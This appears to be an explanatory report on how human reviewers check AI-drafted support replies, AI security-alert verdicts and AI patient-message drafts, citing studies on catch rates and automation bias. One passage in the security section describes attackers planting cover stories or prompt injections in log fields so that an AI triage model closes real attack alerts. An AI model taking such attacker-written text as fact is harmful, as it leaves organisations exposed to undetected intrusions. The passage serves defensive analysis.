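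The politeness of a draft was a poor guide to the quality of its content. The physicians judged that 87 of the 201 drafts built rapport well, but only 43 delivered information well. They also found that 17 drafts handled emotion badly and 9 handled it well. At least one fault appeared in 148 drafts. On average, the physicians would still have used at least part of 57% of the general drafts and 45% of the clerical ones, though they expected to make major edits to many of these.

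The clerical messages are the closest to ordinary customer support, since patients were asking for paperwork, letters, medications and test results, much as a customer asks for an invoice or a replacement part. Faulty information was more common in these drafts (53%) than in the general ones (40%), so the problem was not confined to questions that need medical judgement. These percentages are a poor guide to error rates in a support team today, because the model dates from 2023–24 and could not see clinic notes, and the analysts deliberately chose varied messages. A current support system that retrieves the company's own procedures should make fewer mistakes about how the company works, but it can still write a courteous reply that answers a question the customer didn't ask.

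### A refund ticket from start to finish

The following ticket is invented. On 16 May, a customer writes to an online shop:

> Hello, the coffee grinder from order 40718 works fine, but it's far too loud for our flat. I'd like to return it and get my money back. I'm abroad from 20 May and will post it when I get home on 10 June. Where does the refund go? Helen Marsh

The shop's return policy has five rules:

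1. Customers can return any item for any reason if they hand it to the carrier within 30 days of delivery.
2. Return postage is free with the shop's label.
3. The shop pays the refund within 14 days of receiving the item.
4. Each part of the refund goes back to the payment method the customer used.
5. Only a team leader can extend the return deadline.

According to the account record, Helen Marsh paid £84 for the grinder, £50 of it with a gift card and £34 with a Visa card. The carrier delivered it on 2 May. The system writes this draft and attaches a return label:

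> Hi Helen, I'm sorry the grinder is louder than you hoped. You're welcome to return it, and postage is free with the attached label. We'll refund the full £84 to your Visa card within 14 days of receiving the grinder. Have a wonderful trip!

The draft is friendly, answers her question and contains one false statement and one omission. An agent can find both by working in this order:

1. **Read the message.** Helen wants to return the grinder, asks where the money will go and plans to post the parcel on 10 June. The message contains no complaint, legal request or text aimed at the system.
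2. **Open the account.** The name and order number match. The agent notes the delivery date and the two payments.
3. **Apply the policy to this customer.** Thirty days from 2 May is 1 June, so Helen's plan would make the return nine days late. The refund has to be split between the gift card and the Visa card.
4. **Check each statement in the draft.** The free postage and the 14 days are correct. The refund of £84 to the Visa card is false.
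5. **Look for what is missing.** The agent already knows that the deadline matters to Helen, and the draft doesn't mention it.
6. **Check promises and attachments.** The agent confirms that the label is for this order. They cannot offer to accept the parcel in June without asking a team leader.
7. **Check the tone.** The apology is suitable for a minor disappointment, and the remark about the trip can stay once the deadline is clear.

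The agent then sends a corrected reply:

> Hi Helen, I'm sorry the grinder is louder than you hoped. You can return it free of charge with the attached label, but you'll need to hand it to the carrier by 1 June. Please post it before you leave on 20 May, or ask someone to post it for you, as 10 June would be too late for a refund. Once we receive it, we'll return £34 to your Visa card and £50 to your gift card within 14 days. Have a good trip!

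The deadline is easy to find in step 5 because the agent worked out the answer in step 3, before reading the draft. Working out the answer first takes longer than reading the draft and clicking "approve", since the agent does much of the work that the system was supposed to save.

An agent who checked only the style would have sent the original draft, perhaps after toning down the last line. Helen would then have posted the grinder on 10 June, and the policy would have allowed the shop to refuse her a refund. An agent who checked every statement but skipped step 3 would have corrected the payment details but might still have let her miss the deadline. That omission put the whole £84 at risk, while the false statement affected where £50 of her money would go.

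## Checking an AI summary or verdict on a security alert

A support agent can usually look up the right answer in a policy. A security analyst has no equivalent, because logs record what machines did but rarely why. The system's report offers one explanation of those events, and its summary, its verdict or both may be wrong. These are the faults to look for:

| Fault | Part affected | How the analyst can find it |
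|---|---|---|
| Invented indicator | Summary | Search the raw logs for the exact address, file or account |
| Decisive log line left out | Summary | Read the original events before and after the alert |
| Attacker-written text taken as fact | Summary or verdict | Confirm the claim in a record the attacker could not write to |
| Evidence never gathered | Summary and verdict | Read the list of searches, including those that found nothing |
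| Ignorance of normal activity | Verdict | Check schedules and change records, or ask the machine's owner |
| Real attack judged harmless | Verdict | Look for positive evidence of the harmless explanation |
| Harmless event escalated | Verdict | Look for signs of an attack beyond the event that set off the alert |

### Errors in the summary

An indicator is a trace that links activity to an attack, such as an internet address or a file's digital fingerprint. If the AI invents an indicator (an error of commission), the analyst can catch it by searching the raw logs for the exact value. The strongest models seem to make this mistake less often. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) had 11 models investigate security incidents and ranked the causes of their failures. Hallucination was among the top three causes for two Llama models and OpenAI's o3-mini,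 but not among the main causes for GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the two best models tested.

An indicator can also be real but useless. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) include a summary from their own system that reports 286 failed logins for one user from 127.0.0.1 and lists this address as an indicator. Every computer uses 127.0.0.1 to refer to itself, so the address doesn't identify an attacker. The failed logins may still be part of an attack. If someone guesses passwords through a website, for example, the web server may pass each guess to another program on the same machine, which then records 127.0.0.1 as the source. The analyst would have to match the times of the failed logins against the web server's access log to find where the requests came from.

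Some system designs make it likely that the summary will omit a decisive log line. In the system that Eilertsen and colleagues built, each database search returns at most five rows. The model summarises the results, and a separate call to the same model gives the verdict from the summary alone. A single successful login after hundreds of failures could fall outside the five rows or be left out of the summary, so it would not affect the verdict. The analyst can guard against this by working out which event would change the verdict and searching for it, such as a successful login after many failed ones or a record that a suspicious download was run.

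Logs also contain text that outsiders chose, such as file names and the addresses of the web pages they requested. An attacker can use these fields to suggest an innocent explanation or to attempt a prompt injection. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company network. The model had instructions to treat every field as untrusted, but cover stories in fields the attacker controlled still led it to close alerts about more real attacks. An analyst should therefore note which statements in a summary rest only on text that the suspect could have written. If a job is described as "approved maintenance", the approval should also appear in the change records, where the organisation logs planned work on its systems.

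### Errors in the verdict

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation in which a model found seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes, all from the same internal address. The model classified the alert as a real attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. A second model flagged that a mail program that keeps reconnecting would leave the same records, and that there were no failed logins or connections from outside. The alert was harmless. An analyst can test an escalation like this by setting aside the event that triggered the alert and checking whether anything else suggests an attack. In this case nothing else did, despite the high confidence score.

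AI triage can also miss attacks. In Canale's simulation, which used Gemini models, the LLM removed about 90% of the false alarms it was given but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. The analyst should look for evidence that an event was harmless, because "no sign of compromise" means little if the searches could not have found one.

The kind of evidence depends on the reason for closing the alert. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sort alerts that need no action into four categories, and each calls for a different check:

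- **Suspicious but expected behaviour:** a schedule, an approval or the person responsible should confirm that someone expected it.
- **A flawed detection rule:** the analyst should compare the rule with the event that matched it.
- **Faulty data:** a second source should show the correct value, such as the true location of an internet address.
- **Insufficient evidence:** the alert should stay open, because nobody has established that it is harmless.

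The last category is easy to overlook if the system displays all four as "closed".

### A single prompt and a structured investigation

Eilertsen and colleagues, who work at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, tested how far a model's verdict improves when it can search the logs. They used a public set of logs from a simulated network and took two 30-minute periods from the same web server. In one, an attacker explored the server, guessed passwords and tried to break in. The other contained no known attack. The researchers invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour", and the structured system investigated it as follows:

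1. A fixed query counted the events and listed the most frequent detector messages and addresses.
2. The model chose up to four ready-made searches, could write one of its own, and picked keywords for a text search.
3. Ordinary software ran the searches.
4. The model summarised the results.
5. The model read the summary and judged the alert malicious, harmless or uncertain, or asked for a second round of searches.

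In the single-prompt version, the model went directly from the counts in step 1 to a verdict. The researchers ran both versions 100 times on each period with each of four models: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. Added together, the verdicts were:

| Verdict | Attack, single prompt | Attack, structured | No attack, single prompt | No attack, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
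| Malicious | 0 | 370 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless | 136 | 7 | 177 | 226 |
| Uncertain | 264 | 23 | 223 | 172 |
| Total runs | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* reports that detection rose from zero to an average of 93%. This matches the paper's figures, in which the four models called the attack malicious in 94%, 81%, 100% and 95% of structured runs, an average of 92.5%. The zero means that no single-prompt run called the attack malicious. The paper's text says that all models classed the attack as harmless in these runs, but its table shows that most of the verdicts were "uncertain". Only Gemma judged the attack harmless every time, and it gave the same verdict on the period without an attack.

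Assuming a SOC sends uncertain cases to an analyst, the share of runs in which the attack would have been closed fell from 34% to just under 2%. That is a large improvement, but smaller than the headline improvement.

Only 2 of the 400 structured runs on the harmless period produced a malicious verdict, but 172 (43%) ended as uncertain and would have needed a person to review them. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but never cleared the harmless period, even though 98 of 100 runs included a request for a second round of searches. An analyst could have used its verdicts to decide which alerts to open first, but not to close alerts.

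The single-prompt version saw only the counts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a better procedure from the effect of more evidence. Help Net Security nevertheless describes the data as the same in both versions and attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model. The 400 runs also repeat one noisy attack, so they show only how consistently the models handled that attack. The result could be quite different for an intruder who logs in once with a stolen password.

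### Where investigations fail

Jajodia and colleagues tested more kinds of incident, using 25 exercises adapted from platforms that train junior analysts. They gave the models the evidence files and the tools to examine them, then asked 229 questions about what the attacker did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered 82% of the questions per incident on average, but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved 5. A long report from either model would therefore usually have been mostly correct but contained at least one mistake.

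Both models failed most often because a question depended on an earlier one they had got wrong. If a model fails to extract a malicious PDF from recorded network traffic, for example, it cannot work out what the PDF did. An analyst with little time should therefore start by checking the earliest finding that the rest of the report relies on. The next most common cause of failure was a wrong command, such as running a tool with the wrong settings. The models also did better on some stages of an attack than others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered every question about how attackers had scouted their target, but it and GPT-5 each correctly answered only 74% of those about how attackers had avoided detection.

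The same paper includes a separate triage test with 55 real attacks and 80 false alarms. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the attacks and all of the false alarms, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised 54 attacks and 73 false alarms. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, treated 34 of the false alarms as real. Each alert came with a file of the relevant network traffic, so the models had to interpret the evidence but did not have to find it. This weakens the case for routine use, even though the two strongest models' results look good enough for it.

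Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test the search as well. They replayed four days of logs from a simulated company into a working log-search system and gave GPT-4.1 one alert at a time. The model had to decide what to look up before dismissing or escalating the alert. The researchers compared five ways of organising this work on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The simplest method allowed up to three searches and then a decision. It did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst method missed 70.2%.

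Much of the failure came from how the methods gathered evidence. When none of the searches returned a record, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. One of these four, which chose each search based on the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when it found some. The model tended to treat an empty result as a reason to close the alert, but it may only mean that the model searched the wrong machine or too short a period.

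Poor retrieval does not explain every missed attack. Of the 602 investigations that wrongly dismissed an attack, 211 ended without finding any records. In the other 391, the model had found at least one record, so it either misjudged that evidence or still lacked the part that mattered. Four of the methods also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a wrong dismissal may be final.

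Telling the same model to review its work made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. Most of the changes in the first method involved no new record. An analyst who doubts a verdict should therefore ask for a specific piece of missing evidence, or open it directly, instead of asking the model whether it is sure. A different line of investigation often helped. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five methods, but only 134 by the best single method.

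Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA in which one model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides, using a stricter standard of evidence for dismissing alerts than the earlier methods did. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This result may somewhat overstate its performance because the researchers used the same alerts to diagnose the earlier failures, but AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second simulated company. It missed the other one because it searched for a web address that appeared only once and found nothing except the original alert. All three models treated this as enough evidence to dismiss the alert. To catch the error, the analyst would have needed to search for other requests from the same sender.

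### What benchmarks leave out of a live SOC

In a benchmark, the events that belong to an attack are known, but in a live SOC the "correct" verdict is often just the one an earlier analyst recorded. Attacks are also much rarer there than in these tests. Attacks account for 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH and 41% in Jajodia and colleagues' triage test. If one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, a model that escalated only 2% of harmless alerts would still produce about 20 false alarms for each alert from an attack.

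The meaning of a per-alert miss rate also depends on the mix of attacks. In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of noisy website scanning, and only two came from an intruder trying to gain wider access to a machine. A per-alert miss rate can overstate the danger from scanning, because an analyst may discover the whole attack from any one of a hundred alerts. It can also understate the danger from a quiet intruder who triggers a single alert.

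Simulations tend to have unusually complete logs. Canale's contains records from every layer of the network, so its positive results are best cases, according to the paper. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the paper's detection systems found the test attackers only once within the permitted number of false alarms. Wei and colleagues used records from working SOCs and reported a false-positive rate of 24.9% for a single model with search tools and 14.2% for their system of several cooperating models. Their definition of the rate is unclear, so the figures are best read as a comparison between the two designs.

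Benchmarks also leave out most of what staff know about their own organisation. Tsegai and colleagues note that some alerts are ambiguous without details such as a machine's purpose, an account's role or a record of approved maintenance. Without those details, a model with full access to the network logs could still misjudge such an alert.

### A large encrypted transfer at night

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed a SOC manager whose model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as exfiltration, the theft of data by sending it out of the network. The mistake is understandable because both can appear in network traffic as large encrypted transfers at night, and the model did not account for the backup schedule. This is one person's recollection, with no count of how often it happened.

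Suppose a similar system produces this report:

> Between 02:00 and 03:30, file server FS-02 sent 312 GB of encrypted data to an external address. The volume and time suggest exfiltration. The verdict is "malicious", and the recommended action is to isolate FS-02.

The analyst suspects that this was the backup. They need to open five records to confirm it:

1. **Network flow log**, which lists each connection and its size. All 312 GB went to one address, the one the backup normally uses.
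2. **Backup job log.** The job started at 02:00, finished at 03:30 and reported sending 312 GB.
3. **Storage provider's log.** The company's own account received 312 GB during that time.
4. **Process log on FS-02.** The backup program opened the connection under its usual account.
5. **Settings history and change records.** Nobody has altered the backup job since the last approved change.

The records match, so the analyst changes the verdict to harmless. The summary was accurate except for its suggestion of exfiltration, and isolating the server would have unnecessarily cut staff off from their files.

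The obvious remedy is to give the system the backup schedule. The next time, it might write:

> Between 02:00 and 03:30, file server FS-02 sent a large amount of encrypted data to external storage. This matches the scheduled nightly backup. The verdict is harmless, and I recommend closing the alert.

This is right on most nights. But the schedule shows only that a backup was due, and anyone who knows it can send stolen data at the same hour. In each of the following cases, the backup explanation is wrong:

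| What happened | Records that expose it | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| The backup failed and an intruder sent data to a different address | Backup job log, then flow log | The job stopped with an error at 02:00, but a large transfer still took place |
| The backup ran and an intruder sent more data at the same time | Flow log, sorted by destination | 312 GB went to the usual address and 40 GB to an unfamiliar one |
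| An intruder redirected the backup to their own account with the same provider | Storage provider's log, then settings history | The company's account received nothing, and someone changed the job the day before without an approved request |

In the first two cases, the analyst should next check the process log to find the program that sent the data and the account it ran under. The login records for that account may show where the intruder came in. The program's name is weak evidence of what it is, since an intruder can name any program after the backup tool. The program's location on the disk and its digital fingerprint are better evidence.

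The redirected backup is the hardest case because nearly everything on FS-02 looks normal. The right program ran at the right time, sent the usual amount and reported success. Even the destination address may be unchanged, because a storage provider can use the same addresses for many customers. The analyst needs the provider's log to see that the data never reached the company's account. Another reason to check a log kept elsewhere is that an intruder who controls FS-02 may be able to alter the logs on it. The analyst should then find out who changed the settings and check that person's recent logins, since the intruder may have used a stolen administrator account.

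An unscheduled transfer can also be harmless. If the IT team copied the server's files before replacing the server, the transfer would not be in the backup schedule, but it should be in the change records. The analyst would still need to confirm that the data went to the approved place.

If the analyst has time to check only two records, they should be the flow log and the storage provider's log. If the provider's log shows that the company's account received the full 312 GB, the backup succeeded and went to the right account. If the flow log shows no large transfer to another address, nobody used the backup to hide a second large transfer.

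## How often reviewers catch the errors

In the closest test of draft review, primary care physicians let through about two-thirds of the faulty replies an AI had drafted for their patients. The evidence on security analysts is less direct and comes from small experiments, interviews and usage logs.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues published the physician experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician worked through 18 simulated patient messages, edited the AI draft that came with each one and "sent" the reply. Four of the drafts were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults:

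- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a generic answer about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

The first two are errors of commission and the last two are omissions. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each fault, and only five flagged the child's symptoms. One physician dealt with all four faults. On average, the physicians caught about one-third of the faulty drafts. Most of them missed the false statements as well as the omissions, although omissions may be harder to find in principle.

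For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent it without edits. At least 65% missed the fault, so at least 20%, or four physicians, must have edited the draft but left the fault in place. A support manager would likewise be wrong to treat an edited draft as proof of a careful check.

In a survey after the exercise, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The drafts may have been helpful, since 14 of the 18 had no significant error, but the belief that they were safe is harder to defend because 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one faulty reply. A team therefore can't judge its review process by asking reviewers whether they trust the system.

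The sample is small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss a fault, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate among similar physicians is roughly 43% to 82%. The study also tested only four faults, and physicians might have caught a wrong dose or another patient's name far more often. The results also don't transfer directly to support agents, who often have a written policy to compare with the draft but may know less about their subject than a physician does.

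The simulation could have affected the result in either direction. No patient could come to harm, so the physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work. But they also knew that researchers would examine their replies, which may have made them more careful. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, even though more than one in five was faulty. If they are right, support agents whose system makes an error in one draft out of 50 might catch an even smaller share of the errors.

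### Reviews in live medical work

Clinicians often discard such drafts in real work. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports on 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 529 cases and from a blank reply in 390. Only 227 of the final replies, about a quarter, contained more than 10% of the suggested text. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City used 19.4% of the drafts.

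Fewer faulty drafts may therefore reach patients than the simulation suggests, but low use isn't evidence of good checking. Suppose a system writes 100 drafts, ten of them faulty, and staff use 20 at random because they prefer their own wording. On average, they send two faulty drafts and reject eight, so the catch rate is 80% even though nobody noticed a fault. A manager can see this only by also counting the good drafts that staff rejected. Here they rejected 72 out of 90, which is also 80%, whereas reviewers who can recognize faults reject faulty drafts much more often than good ones.

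The largest study of support agents measured how an AI assistant affected their work, but not how often they caught its errors. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) cites this research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on a company that gave the assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents in stages. The staged introduction let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Calculating a catch rate would also require knowing which suggestions were wrong and what the agents did with them.

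Human review can work much better than it did in the study by Biro and colleagues. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, the reviewers fixed almost nine in ten of the affected notes. The task may explain much of the difference. A clinician who dictated a note already knows what it should say, but a physician or support agent checking a draft has to work out the right answer first.

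### Wrong suggestions about medical images

Researchers studied automation bias long before LLMs drafted replies. Dratsch and colleagues tested it with mammograms and found that accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. An AI suggestion about an image need not come with confident prose, so fluent writing can't be the only reason people accept wrong output.

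The fall in accuracy applies only to images with a wrong suggestion, and an experiment needs to show each reader many of these to measure the effect. A working system should make far fewer mistakes, so accuracy across a clinic's whole workload would fall by much less. However, frequent errors may make readers more careful, in which case the experiment would understate how likely they are to miss a rare error.

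Later research confirms the basic finding but also shows its limits. In one trial, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez calls the evidence of harm preliminary because it comes from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses. Sánchez also chose the studies alone and did not attempt a complete survey.

AI support can mislead its users in some cases and still improve their overall results. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, doctors who read mammograms with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Their reading workload also fell by 44%.

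Too little trust is also a problem. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently left much of the model's diagnostic ability unused. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that human-factors research calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and that false alarms often cause disuse. A SOC could have both problems if its analysts accepted every "harmless" verdict and ignored the "malicious" ones.

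### Experiments with security tasks

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared two groups of master's students with backgrounds in cybersecurity. Eleven students worked without an LLM, and ten could use any LLM they liked. The six tasks covered topics from a professional certification exam, such as recognising fraudulent emails, ranking passwords and responding to suspicious logins.

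The LLM group did better on the easy and medium tasks. The largest reported difference was on a legitimate email, which 88% of the LLM group and 18% of the other group correctly judged harmless. In a SOC, this is equivalent to clearing a false alarm. (The 88% figure fits seven people out of eight but no number out of ten, so some of the LLM group apparently did not answer.)

The results on the hard tasks were mixed. The students had to match four defences with four kinds of threat, and the LLM group more often chose suitable pairs, such as automated response against attacks that flood a service with traffic. But they often chose redundancy (keeping spare systems) against attacks that exploit an unknown software flaw, which offers little protection because the spare systems usually have the same flaw. Several students in the LLM group also answered a related multiple-choice question incorrectly.

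Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports that LLM users "sometimes followed incorrect model suggestions" on harder tasks. Pekaric and colleagues infer from the wrong answers only that the model's guidance may have been less effective. A student who answered wrongly could also have misread good advice or not asked the model at all, as some did on other tasks. To measure how often people follow wrong advice, researchers have to know what the model advised in each case.

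The claim that resilient people make better use of LLMs comes from the same study. The students completed a six-item questionnaire, scored from 6 to 30, about how well they recover from stress. Resilience and accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 in the LLM group, against a non-significant 0.49 in the other group. However, the LLM group's resilience scores had a standard deviation of only 0.88 points, so the correlation depends on differences of a point or two among ten people. On the hard tasks, where resisting bad advice should matter most, the correlation fell to 0.26 and was not significant. A SOC manager has no good reason to choose reviewers by such a questionnaire.

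The groups were also convenience samples whose average ages differed by more than four years, so the study can suggest hypotheses but cannot show that the LLM caused the differences between the groups.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) reports a larger study of 58 people, 34 of whom looked for fraudulent emails and 24 for network intrusions. Working with an LLM reduced false alarms in the email task and missed attacks in the intrusion task. Participants relied more on the LLM when the task was more complex. In the intrusion task, greater reliance accompanied fewer missed attacks, as would be expected if the model was usually right. The model's tone and how definite it sounded also influenced whether people trusted it and changed their decisions.

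An overall improvement can hide some harm. Suppose an analyst correctly judges 70 of 100 alerts alone and 80 with a model's help. The model may have corrected 10 mistakes and caused none, or corrected 20 and caused 10. The total is the same, but in the second case automation bias led the analyst to abandon 10 right answers.

### What practitioners fear and what their logs record

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They asked them to rate five risks of using LLMs: hallucinations, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because practitioners feared it would lead to missed attacks. The researchers supplied the list, so the ratings do not show which risk practitioners would have named first unprompted.

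A few practitioners admitted that they did not always verify the model's output. One SOC manager, the same one whose model kept flagging nightly backups, predicted how the habit could develop. People who found that an LLM worked well in daily life would begin to use it for security, and one day they would skip the review because that was easier. They would then skip it "again and again", until the model was making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

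The practitioners named seven human factors that contribute to over-reliance:

- **Lack of expertise:** analysts who know less about the subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do.
- **Familiarisation:** constant use makes people less able to check independently.
- **Normalisation:** trust grows and behaviour gradually drifts towards uncritical acceptance.
- **Time pressure:** a heavy workload makes the model's answer an attractive shortcut.
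- **Burnout and fatigue:** exhausted people have less capacity for critical evaluation.
- **Presentation:** a wrong explanation can still be coherent and persuasive.
- **Identification:** people feel less personally accountable for a decision they share with an AI system.

This is a useful list of things to investigate, but it contains no measurements. Only seven of the 25 participants were analysts. The rest were engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them, and many of them were probably describing their colleagues. Thurner and colleagues also warn that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check, so more people may skip checks than admitted it.

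Some practitioners believed that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. If so, a SOC that gives LLMs mainly to junior analysts, who are often thought to gain the most from them, relies on the people least able to review the output.

A log study at the security company eSentire is more reassuring. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The most common tasks were understanding or writing computer commands (31%), writing and editing text (22%), and working with code (11%). Analysts asked for a direct answer in only 4% of requests, according to Data Centre Solutions. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves.

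The logs support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. Analysts typically asked the model what a particular command does. If the model described a command that switches off a computer's security logging as routine maintenance, and the analyst closed the alert as a result, the analyst would have made the final decision, but the model's mistake would have determined it. Singh and colleagues did not assess whether the model's answers were correct, partly because they often had no objective standard for a useful answer. The logs also don't show whether analysts checked answers elsewhere. The study therefore shows what analysts wanted help with, but not how often they caught errors.

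The analysts were also using AI differently from analysts who review its triage, who receive a verdict on every alert. They had volunteered for a pilot in which they opened a separate chat tool, without access to the SOC's systems, whenever they had a question. Some of eSentire's analysts asked the model to check their own work, such as whether a search pattern was valid.

The logs are consistent with the interviews. Daily queries at eSentire rose from fewer than ten in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024, mostly because of a small group of frequent users. The rise could reflect the familiarisation that the practitioners worry about, but people can use a tool more often and still check its output carefully.

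### Separating automation bias from other causes

A single wrong approval does not reveal its cause, but each possible explanation predicts a different result when something about the task changes:

| Explanation | Why the reviewer approves the output | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | They lack the knowledge to see that it is wrong | They make the same mistake without any AI output |
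| Fatigue | Their attention has declined | They miss more faults late in a shift, including in colleagues' work |
| Saving effort | They decide that a check isn't worth the time | They check more when mistakes cost more or checks take less time |
| Automation bias | They give the AI's output more weight than it deserves | They answer correctly alone but accept the wrong output, even with time and a reason to check |

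The most useful comparison is between people who receive a wrong AI output and similar people who receive none. In an invented example, a security operations centre randomly divides 80 analysts into two equal groups and shows them the same real attack. Of the 40 who see no AI verdict, 34 recognise the attack, compared with 22 of the 40 who see a wrong verdict of "harmless". The six analysts in the first group who missed it did so without any influence from the AI, because the case was hard or they did not know enough. The second group had 18 misses, and the wrong verdict accounts for the additional 12.

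Those 12 misses may still have different causes. The SOC could repeat the test with new analysts and twice as much time. If 33 of 40 now recognised the attack despite the wrong verdict, most of the 12 misses probably happened because analysts were saving time. If the number stayed at 22, automation bias would be the more likely cause. A record of which logs the analysts opened would also help distinguish those who never looked at the evidence from those who read it and still agreed with the verdict.

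The physician experiment lacks this comparison because every message came with a draft. Some physicians might have overlooked the child's dangerous symptoms even without an AI draft. Accounts of the study mention possible reasons for the missed errors, including automation bias, workload, fatigue and a tendency to stop looking for other diagnoses once one seems plausible. The study measured how many errors got through but did not test these explanations.

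Saving effort on checks can be sensible. If one draft in 50 is faulty and a proper check takes three minutes, an agent spends 150 minutes on checks for every faulty draft. That is hard to justify if a typical fault costs the company a £5 voucher, but easy if it could reveal a customer's address. Skipping checks may also be sensible only for the agent, who gains from it if their manager counts tickets per hour, while the company and its customers suffer from the faults that get through.

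Agents also have to guess how often the system is wrong, mainly from the faults they notice. An agent who checks less will notice fewer faults, conclude that the system is reliable and check even less. A reasonable decision to save time by checking less can therefore lead an agent to trust the system too much without ever deciding to. This may be part of what the practitioners meant by normalisation.

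Research on attention also suggests that these explanations are not sharply distinct. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished automation bias from complacency, a general tendency to rely on automation, and explained both by how people divide limited attention among tasks. On this account, when other work is more urgent, a busy analyst neglects the source that is usually right.

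What looks like blind trust in an AI also seems to depend, at least in part, on how much work it takes to check the output. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation that links to the exact policy clause might therefore help a support agent, while three persuasive paragraphs without a source might make over-reliance worse.

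Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate some of these causes in a SOC. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM, and the researchers would vary whether the LLM's output included reasoning, sources or a confidence level. The groups without an LLM would show how many attacks analysts miss anyway, and comparing juniors with seniors would test the effect of expertise. The same design would suit support agents, who would review a draft reply with the wrong return deadline instead of an alert with the wrong verdict.

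## How review time limits what is caught

Reviewers who skip checks often have more outputs to read than time to read them. The number of errors that get through depends on how much the system produces, how often it is wrong and how often the reviewer catches the fault:

> escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In a hypothetical support team, the AI system writes 1,200 drafts a day, and 60 of them (5%) are faulty. Customers receive 42 faulty replies a day if agents catch 30% of the faulty drafts, and 12 if agents catch 80%.

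Catching more faults takes more reviewer time. Reviewing every draft for 90 seconds takes 30 hours of work a day, while 20 seconds each takes 6.7 hours. If the quick review catches 30% of faults and the slow one 80%, the team spends an extra 23.3 hours to stop 30 more wrong replies, or about 47 minutes for each. The slow review is worthwhile if a wrong reply that gets sent typically takes longer than 47 minutes to put right.

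A better model may not help if agents check less carefully as errors become rarer. If the error rate were 2.5% but agents caught only 60% of errors instead of 80%, the same 12 wrong replies would go out each day.

### When a draft saves time

A draft saves the agent time only if

> reading the draft + checking it + expected editing < writing a reply from scratch

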